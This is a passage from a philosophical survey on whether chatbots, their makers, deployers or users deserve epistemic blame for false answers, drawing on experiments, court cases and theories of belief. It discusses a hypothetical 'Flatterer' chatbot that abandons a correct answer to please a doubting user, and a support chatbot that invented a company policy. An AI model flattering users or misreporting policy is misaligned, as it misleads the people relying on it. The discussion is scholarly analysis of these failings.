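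In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how much people blame humans, companies and machines. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story, with about 43 readers per version. In the story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

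Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. Leaving aside the variation that other factors explained, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for only about 4%. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four situations. But they were about as willing to say that the robot *knew* about the pollution as to say that the human did, and they didn't switch to the more cautious claim that the robot "had information" when that option was available.

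Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people usually blame humans more when things turn out badly. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). If the effect is real, trying to improve machines by blaming them could backfire. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot trained on such feedback might come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm.

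The story is about pollution, so it doesn't show how people would respond to flattery or dogmatism. Stuart and Kneer also don't think that people's willingness to blame machines settles whether machines deserve it. Their favoured explanation for the reversal is that when there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If that is right, people may be less likely to excuse the makers than critics fear. But Stuart and Kneer asked for ratings only of Jarvis, so the results don't show whether the missing blame went to the farming company, the robot's makers or no one.

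## Blame for makers, deployers and users

People who won't blame a machine for a false answer can still blame whoever built the machine, offered it to the public or believed the answer. Sparrow et al. think only people can be responsible in such cases. They start from the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for anything, and argue that machines therefore can't testify to anything.

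### The testimony gap

The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as an action that the speaker must answer for. A plumber who says that a pipe is pure copper commits herself to the claim that it conducts electricity, rules out that it is aluminium, and owes a reason to anyone who challenges her. She must also be ready to act on what she says. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but isn't ready to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what follows from the words and so can't mean them. If asserting requires this kind of responsibility and machines can't have it, then no machine asserts anything, and no machine is to blame when its output is false.

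Brandom also imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell, but the parrot hasn't described anything. Sparrow et al. think the output of AI systems is like the squawk. A person has to vouch for the machine before its output can justify a belief, and can't hand the responsibility back to the machine. "The machine said so" may explain how someone came to make a false claim, but it isn't a reason to think the claim true. People rarely notice that the machine needs vouching for, because someone else has usually done it already.

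The "testimony gap" is most troubling when nobody is willing or able to vouch for a machine. People may still hold someone responsible, perhaps an engineer who doesn't know how the system reached its answer, and Sparrow et al. think this can be unjust. A community can settle who is well placed to vouch for which machines, but it may still discover later that relying on them was irresponsible.

This view is less strict than it sounds. A user who has recorded how often the Flatterer agrees with false claims can learn a little from its agreement, even if nobody else vouches for it. Sparrow et al. can reply that this user has vouched for the chatbot herself. If so, vouching includes ordinary testing, and the argument is mainly about who must answer for a belief, not about whether a machine's output is evidence. The argument also assumes that machines can't be responsible. Sparrow et al. think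 so because machines lack the expressive faces and bodies by which people tell remorse from pretence, though they say that any other reason would do. Anyone who thinks a chatbot can be responsible will reject the argument's first step.

### Speaking through a chatbot

Other philosophers think that when a chatbot answers, a person or a company is making the assertion. Löhr discusses several of these proxy theories in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Philip Nickel thinks that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel think that the systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, much as a lawyer speaks for a client. On a theory like this, it was the company that told the Flatterer's user "closer to a year" and that gave way when the user sounded doubtful.

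Löhr accepts the proxy theory for some exchanges. He imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that adapts to its owner over many months. If the owner orders chocolate through it and socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. But if it wrongly tells the owner that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, because the manual warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and nobody at Amazon chose that sentence or could have predicted it. Yet someone seems to owe the owner something, because assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. If a man tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays, he owes it to that friend, not to the public, to have a good reason for saying so. When Alexa makes the assertion, this obligation seems to fall on Alexa, but Alexa doesn't seem capable of having obligations.

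Löhr concludes that people face a dilemma. Either they broaden their notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or they accept that chatbots don't really speak and that there are no words for what chatbots do instead. He prefers to broaden the notion.

The second option seems to have fewer drawbacks than Löhr suggests. People already say that a thermometer "says" 20 degrees without being mystified by thermometers, and Mallory's idea of make-believe would let chatbot users keep the rest of their vocabulary too. If the reason for broadening the notion of responsibility is that conversations with chatbots are otherwise hard to describe, that doesn't show that chatbots are culpable, just as a $1,000 reward doesn't show that a kitten is dangerous. Löhr's best examples also involve a device that keeps learning in the owner's home. A typical chatbot's parameters stay the same until its developer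 changes them, so the developer has more control over its output than Amazon has over the device's in his story.

A case from April 2025 is awkward for the simplest proxy theory. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a support chatbot at the coding company Cursor told a developer about a new rule limiting each subscription to one device. The chatbot had invented the rule, and one of Cursor's founders wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy. If Cursor speaks through its chatbot, it seems to have announced a policy it never had. A proxy theorist could answer that human representatives also exceed their authority, and that Cursor had authorised the chatbot to explain policies but not to make them. This is a good answer, but it means some of what a chatbot tells people isn't the company's assertion. In those cases, the company's fault would be letting an unreliable representative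 deal with customers.

### What courts have decided

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. According to Business Law Today, it later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's responses. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

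The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, and the total with fees came to C$812.02. The claim was small, and one commentator in The Canadian Press' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* (2024) wondered what a superior court would do with a large one.

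Although legal liability differs from blame, this finding comes close to epistemic blame because the airline was careless about whether its information was true. The airline was at fault as the chatbot's deployer, regardless of who had built the software.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources. The court disagreed, comparing the summaries to misleading newspaper teasers, for which publishers are liable even if nobody reads the full article. According to Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI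 Mode's incorrect*, the court also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since none of the linked websites had made the false claims.

That worry is a good reason to make Google pay, but it isn't evidence that Google was culpable. The court described the summaries as the result of an algorithm, not as an expression of personal conviction, so it could count the words as Google's without supposing that anyone at Google believed them. If epistemic blame worked the same way, Google would be blamed for what it told people and how little it checked, since there was no belief about the publishers to criticise.

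The law remains unsettled. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google said it would appeal, and that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June, though in a different context. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google also failed to end an American defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, though that decision only allows the suit to continue.

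### Whether a company can believe badly

A company can lose a lawsuit whether or not it has beliefs, but blaming it for believing badly assumes that it can have them. In *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, Brown points out that people routinely treat governments and corporations as agents with beliefs and aims. She thinks that if groups are morally responsible, ignorance can plausibly excuse them too. A government might say, for example, that it didn't know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. In *Groups as epistemic and moral agents*, Brown (2024) also offers accounts of group evidence, justified belief and knowledge, which anyone criticising a company as a believer would need.

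Brown argues in *Group Belief for a Reason* that a group can believe something for a reason that none of its members believes it for. Suppose that the directors of the company behind the Flatterer all think it gives sound advice. One has heard this from an engineer she trusts, and another from an outside expert. But the company's official assessment, and every decision based on it, relies on users' ratings, which reward flattery. On a view like Brown's, the company could hold this belief on bad grounds even though no director does. On the rival view, a group's reasons depend on its members' reasons, so it is harder to find anyone who has made this mistake.

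The company might plead ignorance. That excuse is weaker now that researchers have measured how much chatbots flatter people. It would also be weak if the company's own staff had run the tests and nobody had read their report, but only if evidence in an unread report counts as the company's evidence.

A group may be blameworthy without having every capacity that individual people have. Piovarchy, in *Attributionist group agent responsibility*, argues that a group can be morally blameworthy if it can deny that certain facts give it moral reasons, because this is enough for it to have objectionable attitudes towards people. By analogy, a company that dismissed evidence of its chatbot's flattery as no reason to change might be epistemically blameworthy. Whether the chatbot could also meet this low standard depends on whether it can deny that something is a reason, or only produce text that ignores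 it.

Even if companies can be epistemically blameworthy, their failings differ from those of their chatbots. The Flatterer's maker went wrong in its own inquiry into whether the product could be relied on for questions about savings, but it has no view about how long this user's savings will last.

### Training for approval as complicity

Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, offers a way to connect the two failings. He argues that people can share the blame for someone else's epistemic failing, and sets out three conditions that an accomplice must meet:

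- They contribute causally to an epistemic wrong or harm, and not by accident.
- They know that they are contributing, or are culpably ignorant of it.
- They know that what they are contributing to is epistemically wrong or harmful, or are culpably ignorant of that.

Boult's main example is Carl, a newscaster who writes divisive monologues because they raise his ratings and his pay. Carl doesn't believe what he says and can see the flaws in his arguments. His own beliefs may be perfectly rational, but Boult thinks he is still epistemically blameworthy because he knowingly contributes to his viewers' culpable bad thinking.

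Developers who train a chatbot on users' approval ratings clearly contribute to what its users come to believe. Whether they meet the other two conditions depends on what they know. Boult borrows a case in which a man drugs his husband with prescription sleeping pills so he can go out with a lover. A doctor who knows this and prescribes the pills for money is complicit, but one who couldn't reasonably have known isn't. A developer who has seen that the ratings favour flattery, and releases the chatbot anyway because flattered users come back, resembles the first doctor. Most cases are probably harder to judge, since the same ratings also teach a chatbot to be clear and helpful.

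It is harder to say whose failing the developers are complicit in. If it is the Flatterer's, the argument depends on a chatbot being able to commit an epistemic wrong, which is the point in dispute. If it is the user's, and the user was culpably gullible, the developers are in Carl's position. If the user was innocent, the false belief still harmed them, and Boult's wording covers that harm, but then it seems simpler to say that the developers misled the user. Boult's conditions are also only necessary, so meeting them doesn't prove complicity.

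Matheson and Milam would presumably say that the blame for misleading people for money is moral. Boult agrees that Carl deserves moral blame but thinks he also deserves epistemic blame, because the failings he contributes to are epistemic. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who already doubts that epistemic blame exists.

Many people work on a chatbot, and most of them could say that it would have flattered users without their help. Boult considers a similar excuse in the case of a motion that needs three votes and gets four. No single vote was necessary, but each was a necessary part of some set of three votes that was enough to pass it, so each can count as a contribution. This reasoning might even include users who give flattering answers a thumbs up, but most of them don't know what their ratings will do, and unless they ought to know, they don't meet the second condition.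 Boult also allows for degrees of culpability, so whoever decided to train on approval would be more culpable than an engineer who maintained the servers.

### Control after release

Löhr thinks companies aren't responsible for much of what chatbots tell people, because the companies can't predict or control it. In a 2026 article in *Topoi*, Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies have enough control to be responsible. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. Goethe wrote every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, but once it was published he couldn't change the copies people were reading or how they read it. Game developers leave more to their players, but they can watch how people play and release updates. Chatbot companies have the least control over content, since users help shape every conversation. But the companies can monitor conversations, detect patterns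 and change the system at any time. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, for example, the company reduced their capacity for erotic roleplay.

Voinea and colleagues use a minimal standard of moral responsibility, on which people must take reasonable steps to prevent harms that a prudent person would foresee. A company need only foresee the general kind of harm, not a particular conversation. Their argument is about moral responsibility for harms such as suicide, so applying it to the Flatterer extends it. The company could have foreseen that users would bring the chatbot bad plans and that a chatbot trained on approval would praise them, even though it couldn't have foreseen that this user would count the same customers twice. It could also have retrained the chatbot when it praised bad plans.

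The argument is weaker for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't monitor or update those copies, which makes them more like Goethe's novel. The argument also supports only a duty to take reasonable steps, so a company that tested for flattery and reduced it as far as it could might not be blameworthy for the flattery that remained.

### Users who seek flattery or believe it

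The Flatterer's user would lose $72,000 in a year, so anyone who believes that $48,000 will last that long has failed to do a very easy sum. Moffatt, by contrast, couldn't work out an airline's refund policy for himself, and he had asked the airline. How careful users should be seems to depend on how easily they can check an answer and on what they have been led to expect of the source.

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, asks when users are blameworthy for a different mistake, believing on poor evidence that a chatbot is conscious. He uses Lisa Bortolotti's term "epistemic innocence". An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it brings the believer a significant epistemic benefit that no less irrational belief available to them would bring. Peters thinks the belief meets this test for some newcomers to AI, because it helps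 them make sense of the chatbot and an expert's denial seems unintelligible to them. It may also meet the test for some lonely, grieving or ill users, if it helps them keep a coherent sense of themselves.

Two other groups fail the test. Some people know roughly how chatbots work but ignore the evidence because believing that chatbots are conscious is more fun. Some technically trained people ignore it because a conscious chatbot would be good for business. Failing the test isn't enough for blame, since a user manipulated by a chatbot's design may get no epistemic benefit and still have an excuse. Peters thinks both groups are blameworthy because they also neglect an obligation, such as thinking critically, without an excuse.

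Much of this carries over to flattery. Someone who has never heard that chatbots flatter people has some excuse for believing their business plan is excellent. Praise could bring an epistemic benefit if it kept a discouraged user working on the plan long enough to find the double counting. If it only cheered the user up, the benefit would be practical and wouldn't make the belief epistemically innocent.

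A user who knows that the Flatterer flatters, and rewords the question until it agrees, has a much weaker defence. This user is at fault for how they inquire, even if the plan turns out to be good. A user who asks for a pep talk before a meeting and believes none of it does nothing epistemically wrong, but would be at fault if they repeated the praise to an investor as an independent assessment. Sparrow et al. hold that users who pass on a chatbot's claims as true have to answer for them.

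Peters adds that the more companies design chatbots to seem conscious, the more epistemically innocent users will be and the more responsibility developers will bear. Flattery can shift responsibility in a similar way. Users can easily discount gushing praise, but they have less reason to suspect a chatbot's praise when it follows a promise of brutal honesty.

### Whether the blame can be shared

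Blaming the company need not reduce the blame that others deserve. Boult describes a ten-year-old boy whose job is to take out the household's garbage. He forgets to secure the lid, and raccoons make a mess of the neighbour's yard. The neighbour can fairly hold the boy's father accountable, even though the mess is more directly the boy's fault. Similarly, Carl's viewers are still blameworthy for their gullibility even when Carl is blameworthy for exploiting it.

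So a company's guilt doesn't show that its chatbot is innocent. Air Canada's liability doesn't show this either, since employers often have to pay for their employees' careless mistakes, and the employees may still be at fault. Wasserziehr's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* raises the same worry as Killoran and Park, that companies will hide behind their AI systems, but this leaves open whether a company and its system could both be to blame. And if Löhr is right that sometimes no human is responsible for what a chatbot tells someone, it doesn't follow that the chatbot is responsible.

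Some of the views above rule out shared blame between a company and its chatbot. If the company is the only speaker, as proxy theories suggest, the chatbot makes no assertion of its own to be blamed for. And if machines can't be responsible for anything, as Sparrow et al. assume, a chatbot can't take even a small share of the blame. But these views exclude the chatbot because of what it is, so they would exclude it even if everyone at the company were blameless.

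Suppose a firm pays its human advisers a bonus for pleasing clients, and one of them tells a client that $48,000 will last a year. The firm is at fault for offering the bonus, and the adviser is also at fault because he can do the division and knows that a client's displeasure is no reason to change the answer. If the firm replaces him with the Flatterer and trains it on clients' approval, the firm is still at fault for much the same reason. The Flatterer can do the division too, but it is much less clear that it can know that a client's displeasure is no reason to change the answer.

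## Whether a chatbot believes or asserts anything

Knowing that a client's displeasure is no reason to change an answer requires the ability to know things, and most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. If a chatbot neither believes nor asserts anything, it can't believe badly or make careless assertions. It is also unclear what "the Flatterer" refers to, because several different things are involved when a user types a question and reads a reply.

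### What the user would be blaming

A user who blames the Flatterer could have any of four things in mind:

- The trained model is the set of numbers that training produced. Its failing would be a general tendency to give way. But these numbers were the same when the answer was eight months as when it was closer to a year, so the model itself didn't change its mind.
- The conversation is the model as it runs for one user in one chat. It gave the right answer and then abandoned it, so a user could blame it for that particular change. The next chat would be a new target with a clean record.
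- The character is the helpful assistant that the model plays. If this is only a role, blaming it is like blaming Othello for believing Iago on such thin evidence. A theatregoer can do that, but nobody real is culpable.
- The product is the model together with the company's instructions, search tools and stored notes. Its failing could lie in any of these parts.

Whether the target of blame is the model or the product can determine whether a mistake is excused. Suppose again that a search tool gives the Dogmatist a page with the wrong date. The model seems to have an excuse, because a separate tool gave it bad information. The product lacks that excuse because the tool is one of its parts, so the mistake is the product's own. But the company designs and runs the product, so people who blame the product may really mean to blame the company.

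Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review how philosophers have tried to choose between such candidates. The computer hardware is an unlikely candidate because a conversation may start on a server in New York and continue on one in Texas, and each server handles many other conversations. The conversation can still be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares it to an online shopping cart, which customers can use even though it runs on many machines. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the chatbot to the conversation. He thinks users talk to virtual "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs.

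Jonathan Birch thinks even the conversation contains no lasting speaker. In his view, only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step of processing to the next, which is too little to make a continuing mind. If he is right, whatever produced the correct answer about the savings was gone before the user objected. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores the results of its earlier processing and draws on them for each new word. When researchers asked the chatbot Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude wrote the line's first word. Keeling and Street also oppose Birch's view that the characters are only projections in the user's mind (*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, 2026).

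Beckmann and Butlin take the characters seriously too, because some of them are stable and recur across conversations. They tested this on a model that a long conversation had led into the character of a conscious machine. When they asked it ten times who it was, the answer was a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted only the stored results of the model's earlier turns towards the ordinary assistant, and the answer was a language model all ten times.

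If a mind lasts only as long as its character, a conversation that changes character contains two minds, and the later one isn't to blame for what the earlier one said. One problem with this view, which Beckmann and Butlin point out, is that the later character still has access to everything the earlier one stored. People regard Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, as one man who changed. The Flatterer is an easier case, since it seems to be the same eager assistant throughout.

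Asking the chatbot what it is won't help, because its answer may reflect only its training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five answers to what "I" refers to, including the model's weights, a single instance and the whole model family.

### Three theories of belief

On a dispositional theory, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and reason as if it were true. A man who believes his savings will last eight months will say so, and will also start looking for money before they run out. The Flatterer was disposed to say "eight months" only until the user sounded doubtful, which suggests a weak belief or none. But if the user then asked for a month-by-month budget and the money in it still ran out after eight months, the Flatterer would have kept some of the relevant dispositions and changed only what it said when challenged.

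Representational theories also require an internal state that carries the content "the savings will last eight months" and functions as a belief. That state would have to help produce the budget as well as the sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both representations and dispositions to act, and say there isn't decisive evidence on whether language models have the right dispositions.

Interpretationists set a different test. As Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state the view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if people can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. On this view, the system's internal workings don't matter.

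Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test like this on nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do.

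Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that the log-odds of a yes were α + β log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β positive, so that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. They could also check whether a model treated equivalent choices alike. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one gains points on average if 2*z* > 1 − *z*, or *z* > 1/3. A consistent model should therefore take the bet in the same cases in which it acts when told to act on any probability above one third.

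For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking one of the best models for a probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and many were more reluctant to act when the same choice was presented as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the belief belongs to the model or the conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. So the "beliefs" in two conversations with one model can differ, even about the same case, though they often have a lot in common.

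These results are good evidence for machine belief if interpretationism is true. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. The tests were also one-off decisions, so they don't show whether a degree of belief would persist when a user expresses doubt, which is where the Flatterer fails.

### Completing patterns and making judgements

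In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny that language models form beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the model's next-word probabilities guide each step. On their account, the same process produces true and false sentences, and a "conclusion" is only where the walk stops. They think larger models estimate the probabilities better but do nothing different in kind.

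Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare seven stages of human judgement with what happens in a model, and find a gap at each. Two matter especially for blame. People have motives and can monitor their own errors, whereas models, on this account, only compute statistics and produce confident text. People also discover their mistakes by acting in the world, whereas the Dogmatist only ever receives more text. A man who has the wrong date for his train, for example, finds out when he gets to the station.

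Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call some AI systems epistemic agents. They mean systems that can pursue goals, such as acquiring information, without sustained human input, and that actively shape the wider epistemic environment. They leave open whether these systems form justified beliefs, because they think the systems' effects on people are what matter for ethics and safety.

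The two papers use "epistemic agent" differently, so they disagree less than they seem to. An automated scientist could change what a whole field thinks without believing anything. It would be an epistemic agent under Marchal and colleagues' definition but not under Quattrociocchi and colleagues'. The Flatterer hardly qualifies under either, since it responds only when the user writes. Marchal and colleagues' definition picks out systems that people should watch carefully, but it doesn't imply that such a system could be culpable.

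Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make the most ambitious recent case for machine belief. They think that sceptics who argue from how language models work often commit a fallacy by assuming that a system that predicts words does nothing else. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Similarly, a system that predicts words might also believe things. To rule this out, a sceptic would have to show that word prediction explains everything the system does without appeal to beliefs.

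Cappelen and Dever's positive argument starts from what people notice when they use a chatbot, for example that it understands a question about the capital of Spain and answers it. They argue that people are very good at detecting minds and almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, so when huge numbers of people judge that chatbots answer questions, this is strong evidence that they do. Answering correctly is in turn evidence of knowledge, and they infer the chatbot's other mental states in the same way. They treat such behaviour as evidence of belief, not as belief itself, much as a knife in a suspect's hand is evidence of murder, and they accept that other considerations could outweigh it.

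The weak point is the claim about detecting minds. People acquired their good record at this when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Developers have since trained chatbots to continue human writing, which would produce the usual signs of a mind whether or not they had one. Cappelen and Dever reply to a similar worry about ELIZA, the early chatbot that imitated a therapist, by saying that it didn't fool people for long. But ELIZA was simple enough for a short conversation to expose it, while a modern chatbot can keep going indefinitely. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) concludes more cautiously that ordinary practice gives people some reason to attribute undemanding states like belief to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It urges more caution about consciousness.

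Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they argue that mistakes don't rule out beliefs. An older version of ChatGPT named a record-holder for crossing the English Channel on foot, then immediately explained that nobody can cross it on foot. Sceptics conclude from such mistakes that the chatbot has no beliefs. But children and adults also say absurd things, and nobody denies that they have minds. Epistemic blame is for those who believe badly, and nobody could believe badly if bad answers automatically showed that there was no believer. So the Dogmatist's stubbornness is no reason to deny that it believes the date it gives.

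### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model's internal activity differs between true and false sentences. They record the activity while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Probes can do this quite well, which suggests that the activity encodes something related to truth, though it is less clear that this is belief.

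In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters. A model playing Darwin will say, for example, that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They used a probe to score statements on a scale where 0 is typical of statements the model treats as false and 1 is typical of those it treats as true. In the larger of their two main models, ordinary training on in-character answers raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, that model defended these claims just 14% of the time.

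Deeper character training moved the probe readings by about 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. The readings moved most, by 0.28, for denials and endorsements of historical atrocities in a model that narrow training had made broadly malicious. So a model can sometimes say something without internally treating it as true, but some training seems to change more than what the model says. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand, and admit that the probes may be measuring something else, such as how likely a sentence is to appear.

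Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the probe's readings can also reverse mid-conversation. They replayed a script in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The model answered 78% of questions about these topics correctly before the script and none afterwards, and the probe's readings for these questions reversed too. The model still got 95% of general factual questions right, down from 99%.

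In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as the model played each side. A science fiction story, which was more obviously fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs in any deeper sense.

The two experiments used different models, statements and conversations, so it is hard to say why playing Darwin changed so little inside a model and talking about chakras changed so much. The results count against the idea that a model's processing doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood at all, but they don't identify a stable believer. If the candidate for blame is the character, we might expect readings of its beliefs to change with the role. If the candidate is the trained model, the change looks more like an actor learning a part than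 a change of belief. Probes might also help distinguish a chatbot that has lost track of the right answer from one that agrees with something it represents as false.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

A human adviser can assert something to a client without believing it. Mallory thinks a machine could also have beliefs without asserting anything, because a neural network might contain representations while its text meant nothing. A parrot's brain represents things too, but nobody infers from this that its squawks mean anything.

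Mallory gives three reasons to think that chatbot text is literally meaningless. Some philosophers think that words refer to things only if the speaker has the right causal or social relation to those things. Others think that meaning depends on the speaker's intention to communicate. Still others think that speakers must be following conventions, which requires being able to do something else. Mallory doubts that current chatbots meet these conditions, though later ones might.

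In the make-believe that Mallory describes, the chatbot's text is a prop, like a banana that an actor playing Brutus uses to stab Caesar. The banana can stand for a dagger whatever its grower intended. Cappelen and Dever object that real games of make-believe are much freer than our use of chatbots. Children can decide that a broken stick is now a broken sword, or a different weapon, or that it never broke, but nobody decides that a chatbot's sentence about Madrid is really about the fifteenth century.

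Mallory has a reasonable answer, because some make-believe is a way of learning about the real world. People who say the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot would give bad directions if they said it was on the heel. Users who want facts from a chatbot have a similar reason to stick to the usual meanings of its words. This answers an objection to the make-believe theory but doesn't show that the theory is true. Someone who thinks chatbots mean what they say can explain the same behaviour more simply.

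In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. They call speech "soft" bullshit if it is produced without concern for the truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

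This describes the Flatterer quite well, since its answer about the savings followed the user's mood. It fits the Dogmatist less well, because clinging to a date isn't obviously the same as not caring whether it's right. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable solutions, which makes it harder to say that they take no account of truth. Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that ChatGPT aims at truth.

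Even if "bullshit" is the right label, it doesn't settle whether anyone is culpable. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, so it can come from a man who is at fault because he could care and ought to, or from a fortune cookie, which nobody blames. Hard bullshit sounds much more blameworthy, but it requires an intention to mislead, which is harder to establish in a chatbot than a belief about savings.

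Some philosophers argue that chatbots can't even author the texts they generate. An author must be able to explain and justify a text, and readers can blame an author epistemically for ignoring evidence. If nobody can hold a chatbot to account in this way, its texts have no author until a person adopts them, for example by signing a letter it drafted. William Alston's theory of assertion, which like Brandom's makes speakers answerable for what they assert, supports a similar argument.

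These arguments may well be right about authorship and assertion, but they can't show that chatbots are not apt targets of epistemic blame, because they assume it. It would be just as circular to argue that ChatGPT is blameworthy because people say it "wrote" a student's essay. If only something blameworthy can write in the relevant sense, we would have to show that ChatGPT is blameworthy before we could say it wrote the essay in that sense.

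Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, avoids the dispute by presuming that current AI systems have no mental states and treating them *as if* they were human testifiers. A scientist can model gas molecules as billiard balls without expecting them to be shiny. Likewise, someone can use what is known about human experts to decide when to defer to a chatbot. Modelling the Flatterer as a yes-man might be a good way to decide how far to discount its praise, but it doesn't show that the Flatterer is culpable, as a yes-man is.

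### What accounts of epistemic blame require

Some accounts of epistemic blame apply only to targets that have beliefs. Brown's is one, unless someone extends it to assertions. Rettler's and Piovarchy's are others, and they also depend on whether the target was capable of believing better. Evidence like Smolin and Wilder's could help show that a chatbot has beliefs, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is capable of believing better.

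Boult's account doesn't require a chatbot to believe what it says, because asserting something is itself an intellectual act that can fall short of people's expectations. He thinks that Carl, a newscaster who doesn't believe his own monologues, is epistemically blameworthy for them. In Kauppinen's example, friends in a pub respond to what Speculative Sam announces without needing to find out how firmly he believes it. The emotional view could also allow resentment at a careless assertion. If Mallory is right, though, the Flatterer makes no assertions outside a game of make-believe, and blaming it on any of these accounts would require some other failing.

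A functional stand-in for belief or assertion is enough for Heil, since the precautions Heil describes apply to anything that functions badly as a source of information. It may also be enough for Altehenger and Menges, since reproaching a chatbot can be useful even without a theory of belief. But neither view includes the claim that the chatbot is culpable. Someone might say, in Chalmers's style, that the Flatterer is open to quasi-blame for its quasi-beliefs. Unless quasi-blame involves a judgement of real culpability, it is hard to distinguish from Heil's precautions.

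Having real beliefs wouldn't be enough to make a chatbot blameworthy either. Jim, the stroke patient, believes his coffee is soup, but he is not to blame for that belief.

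## Whether a chatbot is responsible for its failings

A dog that hears a key in the lock and runs to the door seems to believe that its owner is home. If it is a neighbour with a key, the dog is wrong, but nobody thinks it should have weighed the evidence more carefully. So even if the Dogmatist really believes it has the right date, it is an apt target of blame only if it is also responsible for that belief.

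### What makes people responsible for their beliefs

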